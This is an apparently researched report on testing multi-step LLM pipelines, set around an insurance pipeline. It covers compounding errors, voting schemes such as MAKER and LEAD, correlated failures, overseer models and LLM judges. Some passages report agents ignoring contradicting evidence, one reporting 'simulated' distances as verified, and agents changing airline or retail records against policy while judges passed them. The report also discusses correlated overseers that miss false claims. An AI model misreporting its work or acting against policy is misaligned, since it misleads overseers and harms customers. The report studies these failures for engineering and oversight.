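| Tools and similar resources, such as parsers and databases | 29.7% | 39.2% |
| The model and its planning | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Prompts | about 1% | about 1% |

In conventional machine-learning projects, by comparison, 24–30% of testing effort goes to the model. Agent developers also rarely use tests designed for variable outputs. DeepEval, a tool that can have a model judge whether an answer meets stated criteria, was used in only 1.1% of the sampled application tests and none of the framework tests.

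Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers prefer to test parts they can control and whose results they can easily check. Many developers replace the model with a fixed reply to make test results repeatable. Using a second model as a judge also takes time and money.

These shares probably understate how much developers test prompts and models. A test function counts once, whether it tries a prompt on one case or on eighty old insurance applications. The study also looked only for Python files whose names began with "test_", so it would have missed evaluation scripts with other names. This may help explain why Dai and colleagues found some form of evaluation or adversarial testing in half of the projects they studied.

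Developers may also test prompts informally. *Testing the Untestable* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 99 reports by students who had built applications with language models. Besides writing unit tests, the students commonly tried out their applications by hand and revised their prompts in response. Manual testing can reveal mistakes, but nobody can rerun the cases when the model changes unless the developer has saved them.

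Companies' private systems may differ from open-source projects. In a survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of 31 respondents with deployed agents said that people checked the outputs, 52% said they used model judges, and 42% said they used rule-based checks. Of 20 systems studied through interviews, 15 had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers. Their teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use.

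One of those teams used agents to help clinicians obtain approval from insurers, and learned of mistakes only through later consequences such as financial losses or delays for patients. A human reviewer can catch such mistakes earlier, but only if the reviewer sees the relevant cases. In the property insurer's pipeline, if a wrong total causes an application to get an automatic quote, the underwriting manager never sees it.

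## How do errors compound across steps?

When a pipeline doesn't check for some kind of error, later steps build on wrong outputs. The simplest model has n steps, each independently right with probability p, and assumes that a single error ruins the result. The run then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With ten steps that are each right 90% of the time, the run succeeds about 35% of the time.

To find the length H at which success falls to some level s, set p^H = s and take logarithms. This gives H × ln p = ln s, so

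H = ln s / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 50% | Steps until success falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | 1 |
| 99% | about 69 | about 10 |
| 99.9% | about 693 | about 105 |

When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, a pipeline can run for roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) steps before its chance of finishing without an error falls to 50%, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows ten times as many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests understate progress. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a test of single steps, but it makes much longer tasks possible.

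The pⁿ model assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, that nothing corrects them, and that any error makes the whole run fail. Real pipelines can break all four assumptions, sometimes in ways that make long runs more reliable than pⁿ predicts.

A result that matches the formula does not necessarily support these assumptions. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) gave models long tasks in a computer terminal, most of them divided into six segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and completed all six in 47% of runs. GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74% and completed all six in 16%. Each average is a geometric mean of the pass rates at each segment, so these figures have to fit p⁶ almost exactly. They show how a modest gap per segment becomes a threefold gap over a run, but not that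 errors are independent.

### Accuracy can fall as a run continues

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning to test whether accuracy stays constant across turns. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn and at looking up or adding numbers as separate tasks. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right by turn 15. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

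Models often do worse as their input gets longer, but Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models' own earlier mistakes also lowered accuracy. They edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. This is probably because models learn to continue text in the way it has gone so far, so a history full of errors makes another error more likely. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

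Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, did not show this effect. The Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single reply. When given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and no more than six for large models that answered without reasoning.

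A pipeline of separate calls gives some protection against self-conditioning, since each model receives only what the program puts in its prompt. Retry loops can remove that protection, because many include the rejected output in the next prompt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models became more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to correct artificial errors often repeated a mistake even after noticing it. If the insurer uses a small model for extraction, it should test whether retries work better without the rejected list in the prompt.

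### Long chains with newer models

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit code. The model had to make 196 tool calls in order and copy four large numbers correctly from each call to the next. Code did the arithmetic, but a single miscopied number would make everything after it wrong.

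If each call is 99% accurate, pⁿ gives a 14% chance that a run will succeed. On one hosting service, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a digest (62%) got it right, which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs produced no digest because the model looped, the model stopped early, or the researchers abandoned the run during development. If these count as failures, the success rate falls to 20%, which still corresponds to about 99.2% accuracy per call.

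Success depended heavily on whether the program returned the model's earlier reasoning to it on each turn. Without this reasoning, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. But Sinha and colleagues found that removing older turns helped models without reasoning. The difference may be due to the tasks. Keeping a running total requires only the latest answer, while the model computing MD5 also had to track its position in a 64-round procedure. Developers therefore have to test how much history each step needs.

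Newer models also do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asked models to write code for 3D scenes in which one event causes the next. At 13 steps, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what they scored on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell least when it ran in Codex CLI, so the software around a model also matters. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), frontier models made substantial progress on tasks of up to three hours but failed to complete most of them.

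The number of calls in a trace can be a poor measure of how many turns a task needs. Huang and colleagues estimated the fewest turns a model needed to finish each task when told to be brief. Of the tasks that earlier automated methods generated and a model could solve, 94% needed at most three turns, although models often took more. This minimum predicted how often other models failed, and adding the number of turns a model actually took did not improve the prediction.

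### Errors cluster, and some do no harm

Errors are rarely spread evenly across inputs. In the earlier example, the error rate was 64% for poor scans, which made up a tenth of applications, and 4% for the rest. If all ten steps had these rates, almost no poor scans would get through without an error, but 66% of the other applications would. The overall success rate would be about 60%, instead of the 35% that pⁿ gives for the same 10% average error rate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding is a useful baseline but not a confirmed law, and that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

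Models also correct some of their errors. *MASIF* (2026) catalogued local errors in multi-agent systems. In 20.3% of cases, the agent that made the error repaired it in the same turn or the next, and in 14.3% it worked around the error. A fixed pipeline provides fewer chances for correction, because the extraction model doesn't get its list back unless the program returns it.

An uncorrected error may not change the decision. If the materiality model labels the $600 sign "material", the total rises from $283,000 to $283,600 and the application goes to a manager either way. But if extraction misses the $140,000 fire, the decision will be wrong even if every later calculation is right. *RiskReason* (2026) reports similar failures in financial tasks, where models did most of the calculations correctly but failed to carry an updated balance forward, which invalidated the final decision.

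For the insurer, pⁿ is therefore most useful as a rough estimate of the share of runs with no errors. Only tests of the whole pipeline can measure how many decisions are wrong.

### How MAKER completed a million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system designed to make errors so rare that even a very long chain of steps would succeed. MAKER solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

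MAKER works as follows:

1. It divides the task into the smallest possible steps, so each model call makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns its move and the new position.
2. It calls the model several times for the same step.
3. It discards any reply that is malformed or longer than 750 tokens, and asks again.
4. It counts identical answers as votes, and continues until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
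5. It passes the winning position to the next step.

Suppose a reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. If replies are independent, the right answer wins the vote with probability

pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ] = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ].

The chance that all n steps are right is the chance that one step is right, raised to the power n. With p = 0.999 and a million steps, a pipeline that uses a single reply per step will almost certainly fail. The chance of success is about 35% with k = 2 and about 99.9% with k = 3.

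The cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. To succeed with probability s, MAKER needs

k ≥ ln(s^(−1/n) − 1) / ln((1 − p) / p),

rounded up to a whole number. This grows in proportion to ln n, so the total cost grows in proportion to n × ln n. For a 95% chance of success at p = 0.999, k is 2 for a thousand steps and 3 for a million, which means the cost per step rises by only about half. Larger steps are far more expensive, because votes count only if the whole sequence of moves matches. With p = 0.99, asking for a thousand moves per call would cost more than 10,000 times as much as asking for one.

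MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly using the small model GPT-4.1 mini and k = 3. Most steps needed three or four votes, but one needed 18.

Discarding malformed or overlong replies helped mainly because errors were not fully independent. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, they would have expected one or two such steps at most, but there were many more when the program repaired malformed replies instead of rejecting them. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Malformed or rambling replies were thus more likely to have wrong content. Pipelines that automatically repair broken JSON discard this warning sign, and constrained decoding may hide it, since every completed reply then has the right form.

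### What the puzzle supplied in advance

The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined what counted as a step, so the model never had to plan and needed only the current position and previous move as input. Each step had one right answer under the strategy, so code could compare votes exactly. Because the researchers knew the solution, they could also measure p beforehand.

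The insurance pipeline has only some of these advantages. Code could compare amounts from several extractions, but two good notes to the manager will almost never be identical. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, although that model could also be wrong. The materiality step may not divide into smaller parts.

Voting also doesn't help if a model keeps making the same mistake. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) sampled two small models repeatedly on mathematics and programming problems. Depending on the model and the set of problems, about 40% to 62% of wrong replies repeated an earlier wrong answer or failed in exactly the same way. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, majority voting improved a 12-billion-parameter model only marginally, and much less than letting it reason did.

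### Steps that voting cannot fix

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried the same approach, supplying the strategy and asking for one move per call, on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, two rows of n coloured pieces must swap places on a narrow board. The models made almost no errors on most steps, but were wrong more than half the time on a few. The hard steps differed from model to model, so the difficulty did not come from the puzzle alone.

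When a single wrong answer is more likely than the right one, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and the wrong answer has 0.6, the voting formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10. Each later call receives only the resulting board, so nothing in the chain can reveal the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

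Their remedy, LEAD, gives the model more context on difficult steps:

1. It samples several independent answers for the next step, and accepts the answer if they all agree.
2. If they disagree, it asks the model to work out eight steps instead of one, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it.
3. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already accepted.
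4. Each remaining sequence votes for its version of the disputed step, until one version leads by three.

Looking ahead helps because a wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, and because a step that is hard at the start of a reply can be easier in the middle. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

| Pieces per side | Moves | One step per call, with voting | LEAD |
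|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

On the largest of these puzzles, LEAD used almost five times as many tokens as voting. LEAD can also miss an error when all the first answers share it. This happened often enough with GPT-5.2 on a larger puzzle that Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the number of first answers to 70.

Some of these errors would have been easy to catch in code. On o4-mini's hardest steps, the usual mistake was to drop one piece from a long row of identical ones, which made the board too short. A postcondition that counts the pieces would reject such a board before the vote. MAKER had a check of this kind, which rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Before adding more votes, a developer should look at which errors the model makes and whether code can detect them.

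Some errors in the MD5 runs also recurred in the same place. In seven long runs, all of which failed, the model jumped from round 39 to round 48. Code that checked the round number would have caught the skip immediately.

### A ten-step chain with checks

Suppose a pipeline has ten steps, each wrong 10% of the time, and any error makes the final result wrong. The check described earlier catches 80% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of right ones, which leaves 2.3% of accepted outputs wrong. A run that passes all ten checks is right with probability 0.977¹⁰, or about 79%, compared with 35% for a run without checks.

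For 10,000 applications, with independent errors and a clerk who handles any application that runs out of attempts, the expected results are:

| Checks on each step | Right | Wrong | Sent to a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,487 | 6,513 | 0 |
| Catches 80% of errors, one attempt | 2,088 | 543 | 7,369 |
| Catches 80% of errors, up to three attempts | 7,782 | 2,024 | 194 |
| Catches 90% of errors, up to three attempts | 8,686 | 1,071 | 243 |

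With one attempt per step, the checks stop almost three-quarters of applications, so a long pipeline needs retries to be of much use. But retries also let more wrong results through, as they do with a single step. Even with three attempts and a check that catches 90% of errors, about one completed application in nine is wrong. Voting could do better if the steps suited it. With p = 0.9 and k = 3, the formula gives a 98.6% chance that all ten steps are right.

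The insurer could instead run all ten steps and check only the final result. If that check were just as accurate, 28% of accepted results would be wrong, compared with 21% with a check on every step. Every rejection would also mean repeating the whole chain, so with unlimited retries the pipeline would need about 22 model calls for each accepted result, compared with about 11 when it checks each step.

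### How an early error passes later checks

These calculations assume that each check catches the same share of errors in its own step. They don't account for whether a later check can catch an error from an earlier step, and often it cannot. Suppose the extraction model misses the $48,000 theft but extracts everything else correctly.

| Step | What the code checks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The list fits the schema, and every amount occurs in the documents | Passes, since the listed losses are all real |
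| Merging | The step returns no more records than it received | Passes, with four records in and three out |
| Materiality | Every label is valid and refers to a loss on the list | Passes |
| Referral | The total is the sum of the material losses | Passes, with a total of $235,000 |

The total is below $250,000, so the application gets an automatic quote. Each later check compares a step's output with its input, which was already incomplete. Adding more of these checks would not reveal the theft, because only the original documents mention it.

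Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that damaging errors usually enter early. They had Claude read the full traces of 95 failed runs, nearly all from two multi-agent question-answering systems, and identify the earliest error that led to each failure. In the larger of their two collections of traces, the typical error entered 18% of the way through a run and became visible after a median of another 67% of the run's length.

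In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, but in 60 of these the agents either never mentioned the evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents, tools or verifiers flagged an error in 29, and the system retried, replanned or responded in some other way in 34, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false assumption behind it. These results do not show that recovery never works, because a sample of failed runs would leave out any that recovered.

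### Where to put checks

Wang and colleagues also had Claude judge which kinds of control could have detected each error and acted on it. According to Claude, an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have done so in 74% of the failures, and a task contract fixed at the start in 67%. Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting could have caught 43%, and recording the source of each stored fact 38%. Claude based these judgments on existing traces, and nobody reran the systems with the controls in place. In 59% of the runs where human annotators had marked a decisive step, Claude placed the error's origin within one step of it.

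For the insurer, a strong check is most valuable right after extraction, because every later step depends on that list. The check could use the printed total mentioned earlier or the number of claims printed on each loss run, and either could reveal the missing theft. A rejection at this point also requires repeating only one step.

Later steps also need access to the evidence. If each record keeps its page reference, a later check can confirm the amount against that page. This would not reveal an omitted loss, which has no record, so the pipeline needs to keep the documents available as well as the extracted list.

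Another check belongs just before an action that is hard to undo, which here is sending the quote. The pipeline could run a second extraction on the original documents to get a new total for each application about to receive an automatic quote. Applications going to a manager need this less because a person will see them, so the check can concentrate on errors that make the total too low. This single check covers mistakes in all the earlier steps.

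The code at this point should also check that the result came from the step meant to produce it. In 26 of 58 runs of one system that Wang and colleagues examined, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had given.

When a late check fails, the program should return to the step where the error entered. Repeating only the referral step would add up the same incomplete list again. Restarting from an earlier point may not be enough, because in 56 of the 95 failed runs the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, and a restart would have repeated it. If the extraction prompt limits the model to the summary page, another attempt will miss the theft again. A second extraction with a different prompt has a better chance of finding it, unless both models tend to miss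 the same things.

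## Do steps and the models that check them fail together?

A second extraction can reveal a missing loss only if it includes that loss. Suppose each of two extractions omits a loss on 10% of applications. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 10% × 10% = 1% of applications. But if both use the same model, they may fail on the same poor scans, and both could be wrong on as many as 10%.

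Multiplying the reliabilities of steps, as in the pⁿ model, also assumes that the steps fail independently. If they don't, the result may be too high or too low, depending on how the steps are connected.

### Dependence helps a chain and hurts a backup

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that two model calls succeed, and let c be the covariance of their successes. It measures how much more often they succeed together than independence predicts. Then

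P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + c

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + c.

The same c appears in both lines, so calls that tend to succeed together also tend to fail together. For two calls that each succeed 90% of the time, a covariance of 0.04 has this effect:

| Outcome | Independent | c = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 81% | 85% |
| Exactly one succeeds | 18% | 10% |
| Both fail | 1% | 5% |

If the calls are successive steps that must both succeed, multiplying their success rates is slightly too pessimistic, because it predicts that the chain works 81% of the time when it actually works 85% of the time. If the second call is a backup for the first, multiplying their failure rates is far too optimistic. The insurer would expect both to fail on 1% of applications, but they actually fail on 5%. A reviewer model creates the same problem when it approves a wrong answer because it would have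 made the same mistake.

### When do two contracts combine?

Bhardwaj and colleagues, who attach probabilities to contracts, give four conditions for letting step A hand its work to step B:

- The types that A returns fit the types that B accepts.
- A's postcondition, together with any guarantee about the handover itself, implies B's precondition.
- A's contract allows nothing that B's contract prohibits.
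- If A violates a soft constraint and recovers, the result still satisfies B's precondition.

These conditions are enough when every step always meets its contract. To combine probabilities, Bhardwaj and colleagues need a fifth condition, that B's chance of meeting its contract, given a sound handover, does not depend on whether A met its own. The chance that the chain complies is then at least p_A × p_B × p_h, where p_h is the probability that the handover is sound.

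Steps that use the same model can easily break the fifth condition. Suppose one previous insurer describes losses with unusual abbreviations that the model often misreads. Extraction and merging are then both more likely to fail on that insurer's files, even when the list passed to the merging step has the right format.

### How often do two agents fail together?

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the fifth condition in 18,000 runs, after publicly committing to their hypotheses and main analysis. In each run, one agent handed its work to another on a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code scored both agents. The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B, and the second used one of three models, with 6,000 runs for each.

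| Second agent's model | Second agent failed | Both failed, as a share of runs in which either failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 50.8% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 36.9% | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if failures were independent. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 36.3% of runs, compared with the 14.6% expected if failures were independent.

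The handover could explain some of this, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second one's task harder. But the pattern also appeared in smaller experiments in which the agents worked separately. In one, two agents using the same model both failed in 83% to 85% of the runs in which at least one failed.

Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association in all three designs that Bhardwaj and colleagues tried. Choosing a model from a different vendor had no consistent further effect, contrary to their prediction. The table's higher percentage for a different vendor (79.4%, against 73.6% for Ministral 8B) does not show that changing vendors makes shared failure more common. Ministral 8B is a weaker model that often failed alone, which lowers its percentage. The odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences, and the two models' odds ratios did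 not differ significantly.

The vendor result comes from only one alternative model from each side, so it is weak guidance on which companies' models to combine. The substitutes also differed from the original in ability, and the experiment could not separate the effect of ability from the effect of making different kinds of mistakes. Stronger models fail less often, but their failures are not necessarily independent. When Grok 4.5 was the first agent, it failed in only 33 of 1,901 runs, but the second agent also failed in all 33.

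### What shared errors do to a vote

Suppose three workers each succeed 61% of the time, as Mistral Small 24B did in one of the experiments, and the program accepts whatever at least two of them get right. If the workers are independent, the vote succeeds with probability

3 × 0.61² × 0.39 + 0.61³ ≈ 0.66,

so it fails 34% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that with the dependence they measured, it would fail about 37% of the time. A single worker fails 39% of the time, so shared errors remove more than half of the expected benefit.

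The 37% is an illustration, because success rates for single workers and pairs do not determine how often a three-way vote fails. Different patterns of joint success and failure can produce the same rates. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that if every model in a larger group gets a question wrong, no method of voting or choosing among their answers can produce the right one. Correlations between pairs do not determine how often this happens. On one set of mathematics problems, all 17 models failed together 5.2% of the time, which limits the accuracy of any such method to 94.8%.

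### What can be guaranteed without independence?

A chain of m steps has a minimum reliability that holds under any kind of dependence. The chance that at least one step fails cannot exceed the sum of the steps' failure rates, so

P(all succeed) ≥ max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)).

For four steps that each succeed 75% of the time, this gives a minimum success rate of 3 − 3 = 0 for the chain. The chain always fails if each step fails on a different quarter of the applications. It succeeds 75% of the time if all four steps fail on the same quarter, and 32% of the time if they fail independently.

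The bound is much more useful when steps are reliable. If ten steps each succeed 99% of the time, all ten must succeed in at least 90% of runs, and assuming independence raises that figure only to 90.4%. A team with steps this reliable can therefore drop the independence assumption with almost no change to its estimate.

For less reliable steps, measuring how often pairs succeed together raises the guaranteed minimum success rate for all the steps together. In another example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, three steps each succeed 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. Given only the individual rates, the three steps might never all succeed in the same run. But the runs in which steps 1 and 2 succeed and the runs in which steps 1 and 3 succeed both fall within the 60% in which step 1 succeeds. These two groups must overlap, so all three steps succeed in at least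 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of runs.

For longer chains, a computer can search all the joint distributions that fit the measurements and find the lowest possible overall success rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this for four workers and 717 tasks. Using the success rates for individual workers and pairs, they could guarantee with 95% confidence that all four would succeed on at least 24.6% of tasks. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the guaranteed rate to 41.2%. The observed rate was 53.3%, and most of the remaining gap came from the limited number of tasks.

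Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence instead can overestimate how often all the steps succeed. In the three-step example, such a model estimates 39% even if the true figure is 33%. In simulations of that case, a nominal 95% lower bound was correct only 36% of the time with 250 runs and 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong number.

If the insurer can run the entire pipeline on the same applications, it can measure the overall success rate directly and skip these calculations. The bounds help when it has tested only smaller groups of steps together. Either result applies only to the model versions, pipeline design and mix of applications in the test.

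### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. This suggests that improving accuracy alone will not make models' errors independent.

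The same problem affects programs that people write. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote a missile-launch decision program from one specification, and the programs shared many more failures than would be expected if they failed independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages, running each on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

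Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, compared with 131 for a majority vote of three, and 68% of the possible groups of three had no failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covered twelve models and 224 problems, also found that mixing models helps, but only partly.

If the insurer's prompt doesn't specify whether "the last five years" refers to when a loss happened or when the business reported it, two excellent models may both misread it in the same way. Clarifying this in the prompt would help more than adding a third model.

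### Two overseers from different families

Companies sometimes choose a checking model from a different family, meaning a different line of models, in the hope that it will have different blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. Pairs of models judged the same claims, and the researchers counted false agreement, in which both accept a false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are now the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

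false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is the effect of correlation. Gorbett and colleagues obtained the models' judgments mainly with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, choosing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

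The formula shows why diversity helped so little. If two overseers from one family each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Independent errors would account for 4.0%, and the correlation adds 5.8%. If replacing one overseer with an equally accurate model from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26, this false agreement falls to 8.2%. But if the new model accepts 26% of false claims, false agreement is 9.8% again.

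The experiment had a similar problem because two families had only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues excluded them, family diversity reduced false agreement by about one percentage point with one type of probe and not at all with the other. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, so the insurer would learn more from testing specific pairs on its own applications than from knowing the models' families.

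The models judged fixed claims without first writing out any reasoning. The results may differ for a reviewer that reasons at length or one that checks another model's work, where Gorbett and colleagues suspect errors may be more correlated.

A program can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It asks each overseer about a claim and its opposite, such as "these records describe the same fire" and "these records describe different fires". If both overseers accept both claims, they have made a shared error. If both accept only the false claim, the test misses the error. After correcting for models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this method exposed between 30% and 78% of false agreements in models' written answers, depending on the data.

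### How to validate a model judge

A model judge, which is a language model that decides whether an output is acceptable, can serve as a test oracle for outputs such as the note to the manager. But its pass rate is usually not the true share of good outputs. Suppose a judge catches bad notes with probability d and rejects good ones with probability f. If a share θ of the notes are good, the judge will pass

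p = θ(1 − f) + (1 − θ)(1 − d).

A checker that catches 70% of bad notes (d = 0.7) and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones (f = 0.1) passes 87% of notes when 95% are good, and 66% when 60% are good. Its pass rate is therefore too low for a good system and too high for a poor one.

Such a judge also makes regressions harder to detect. If the share of good notes falls from 95% to 90%, the judge's pass rate falls only from 87% to 84%. Detecting that drop with 80% power takes about 1,700 runs of each version, compared with 340 for a perfect judge.

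Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct the pass rate using human labels:

1. People label a sample of outputs, and the judge evaluates the same sample.
2. The team estimates d from the outputs that people called bad and f from those they called good.
3. It runs the judge on the full test set and calculates the corrected share of good outputs, θ = (p + d − 1) / (d − f).
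4. It reports a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in d and f as well as in p.

In one of their examples, a 95% confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide required about 200 human labels, half for good outputs and half for bad. If 95% of the insurer's notes were good, a random sample of 200 would contain only about ten bad ones, so the insurer should deliberately look for more bad notes to label.

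The correction still works if the share of good notes changes, as long as d and f don't, but a new model can change both. Kim and colleagues found that judges gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it makes the same mistake. If the insurer switches to a cheaper extraction model, the judge may therefore miss part of the decline in quality. The insurer should label a new sample whenever it changes the judge or the model it is testing.

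*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 36 of 49 studies reported no test for bias in the judge model.

### Agreement, consistency and bias

A high rate of agreement with people can be misleading. If 95% of notes are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with the underwriters 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

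Kappa corrects agreement for chance, so a judge that approves everything has a kappa of 0. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which asks which of two answers people prefer, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. The correction for chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70 if chance agreement were 50%. The agreement figure also left out cases that people called a tie, which may account for much of the rest.

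Judges' kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but had a kappa of only 0.28 on JudgeBench. A judge's score on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another task.

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. In a repeated test, Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Several recent models had almost no position bias. When a judge compares two notes, one from an old prompt and one from a new prompt, the insurer can check for this bias by swapping their order. Norman and colleagues found little bias towards longer answers, a common problem in earlier judges, although they tested only one set of instructions.

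Other information in the prompt can influence a judge too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites studies in which labels such as "expert" or scores from an earlier evaluation changed judges' verdicts. To keep a second opinion as independent as possible, the insurer should hide the first model's confidence and any earlier approval from the judge.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested judges on 2,160 customer-service conversations in which agents could change airline or retail records. The main judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the conversations. But it agreed only 56.2% of the time with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one.

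Im also had people label 120 conversations, and they found 11 in which the agent changed the database against company policy. In one, the agent wrongly cancelled a reservation, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it. The main judge passed at least 10 of the 11, even with the policy or the full transcript in its prompt. A stronger judge passed six. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations people had labelled correct.

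A simple rule in code caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was expected with whether one occurred. The rule had an advantage because the benchmark supplied the expected answer. The insurer's code can derive that answer from the referral rule, but will get it wrong if an earlier step has made the total too low.

### Panels of judges

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth roughly

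k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent judges. With nine judges and φ = 0.39, this is about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6.

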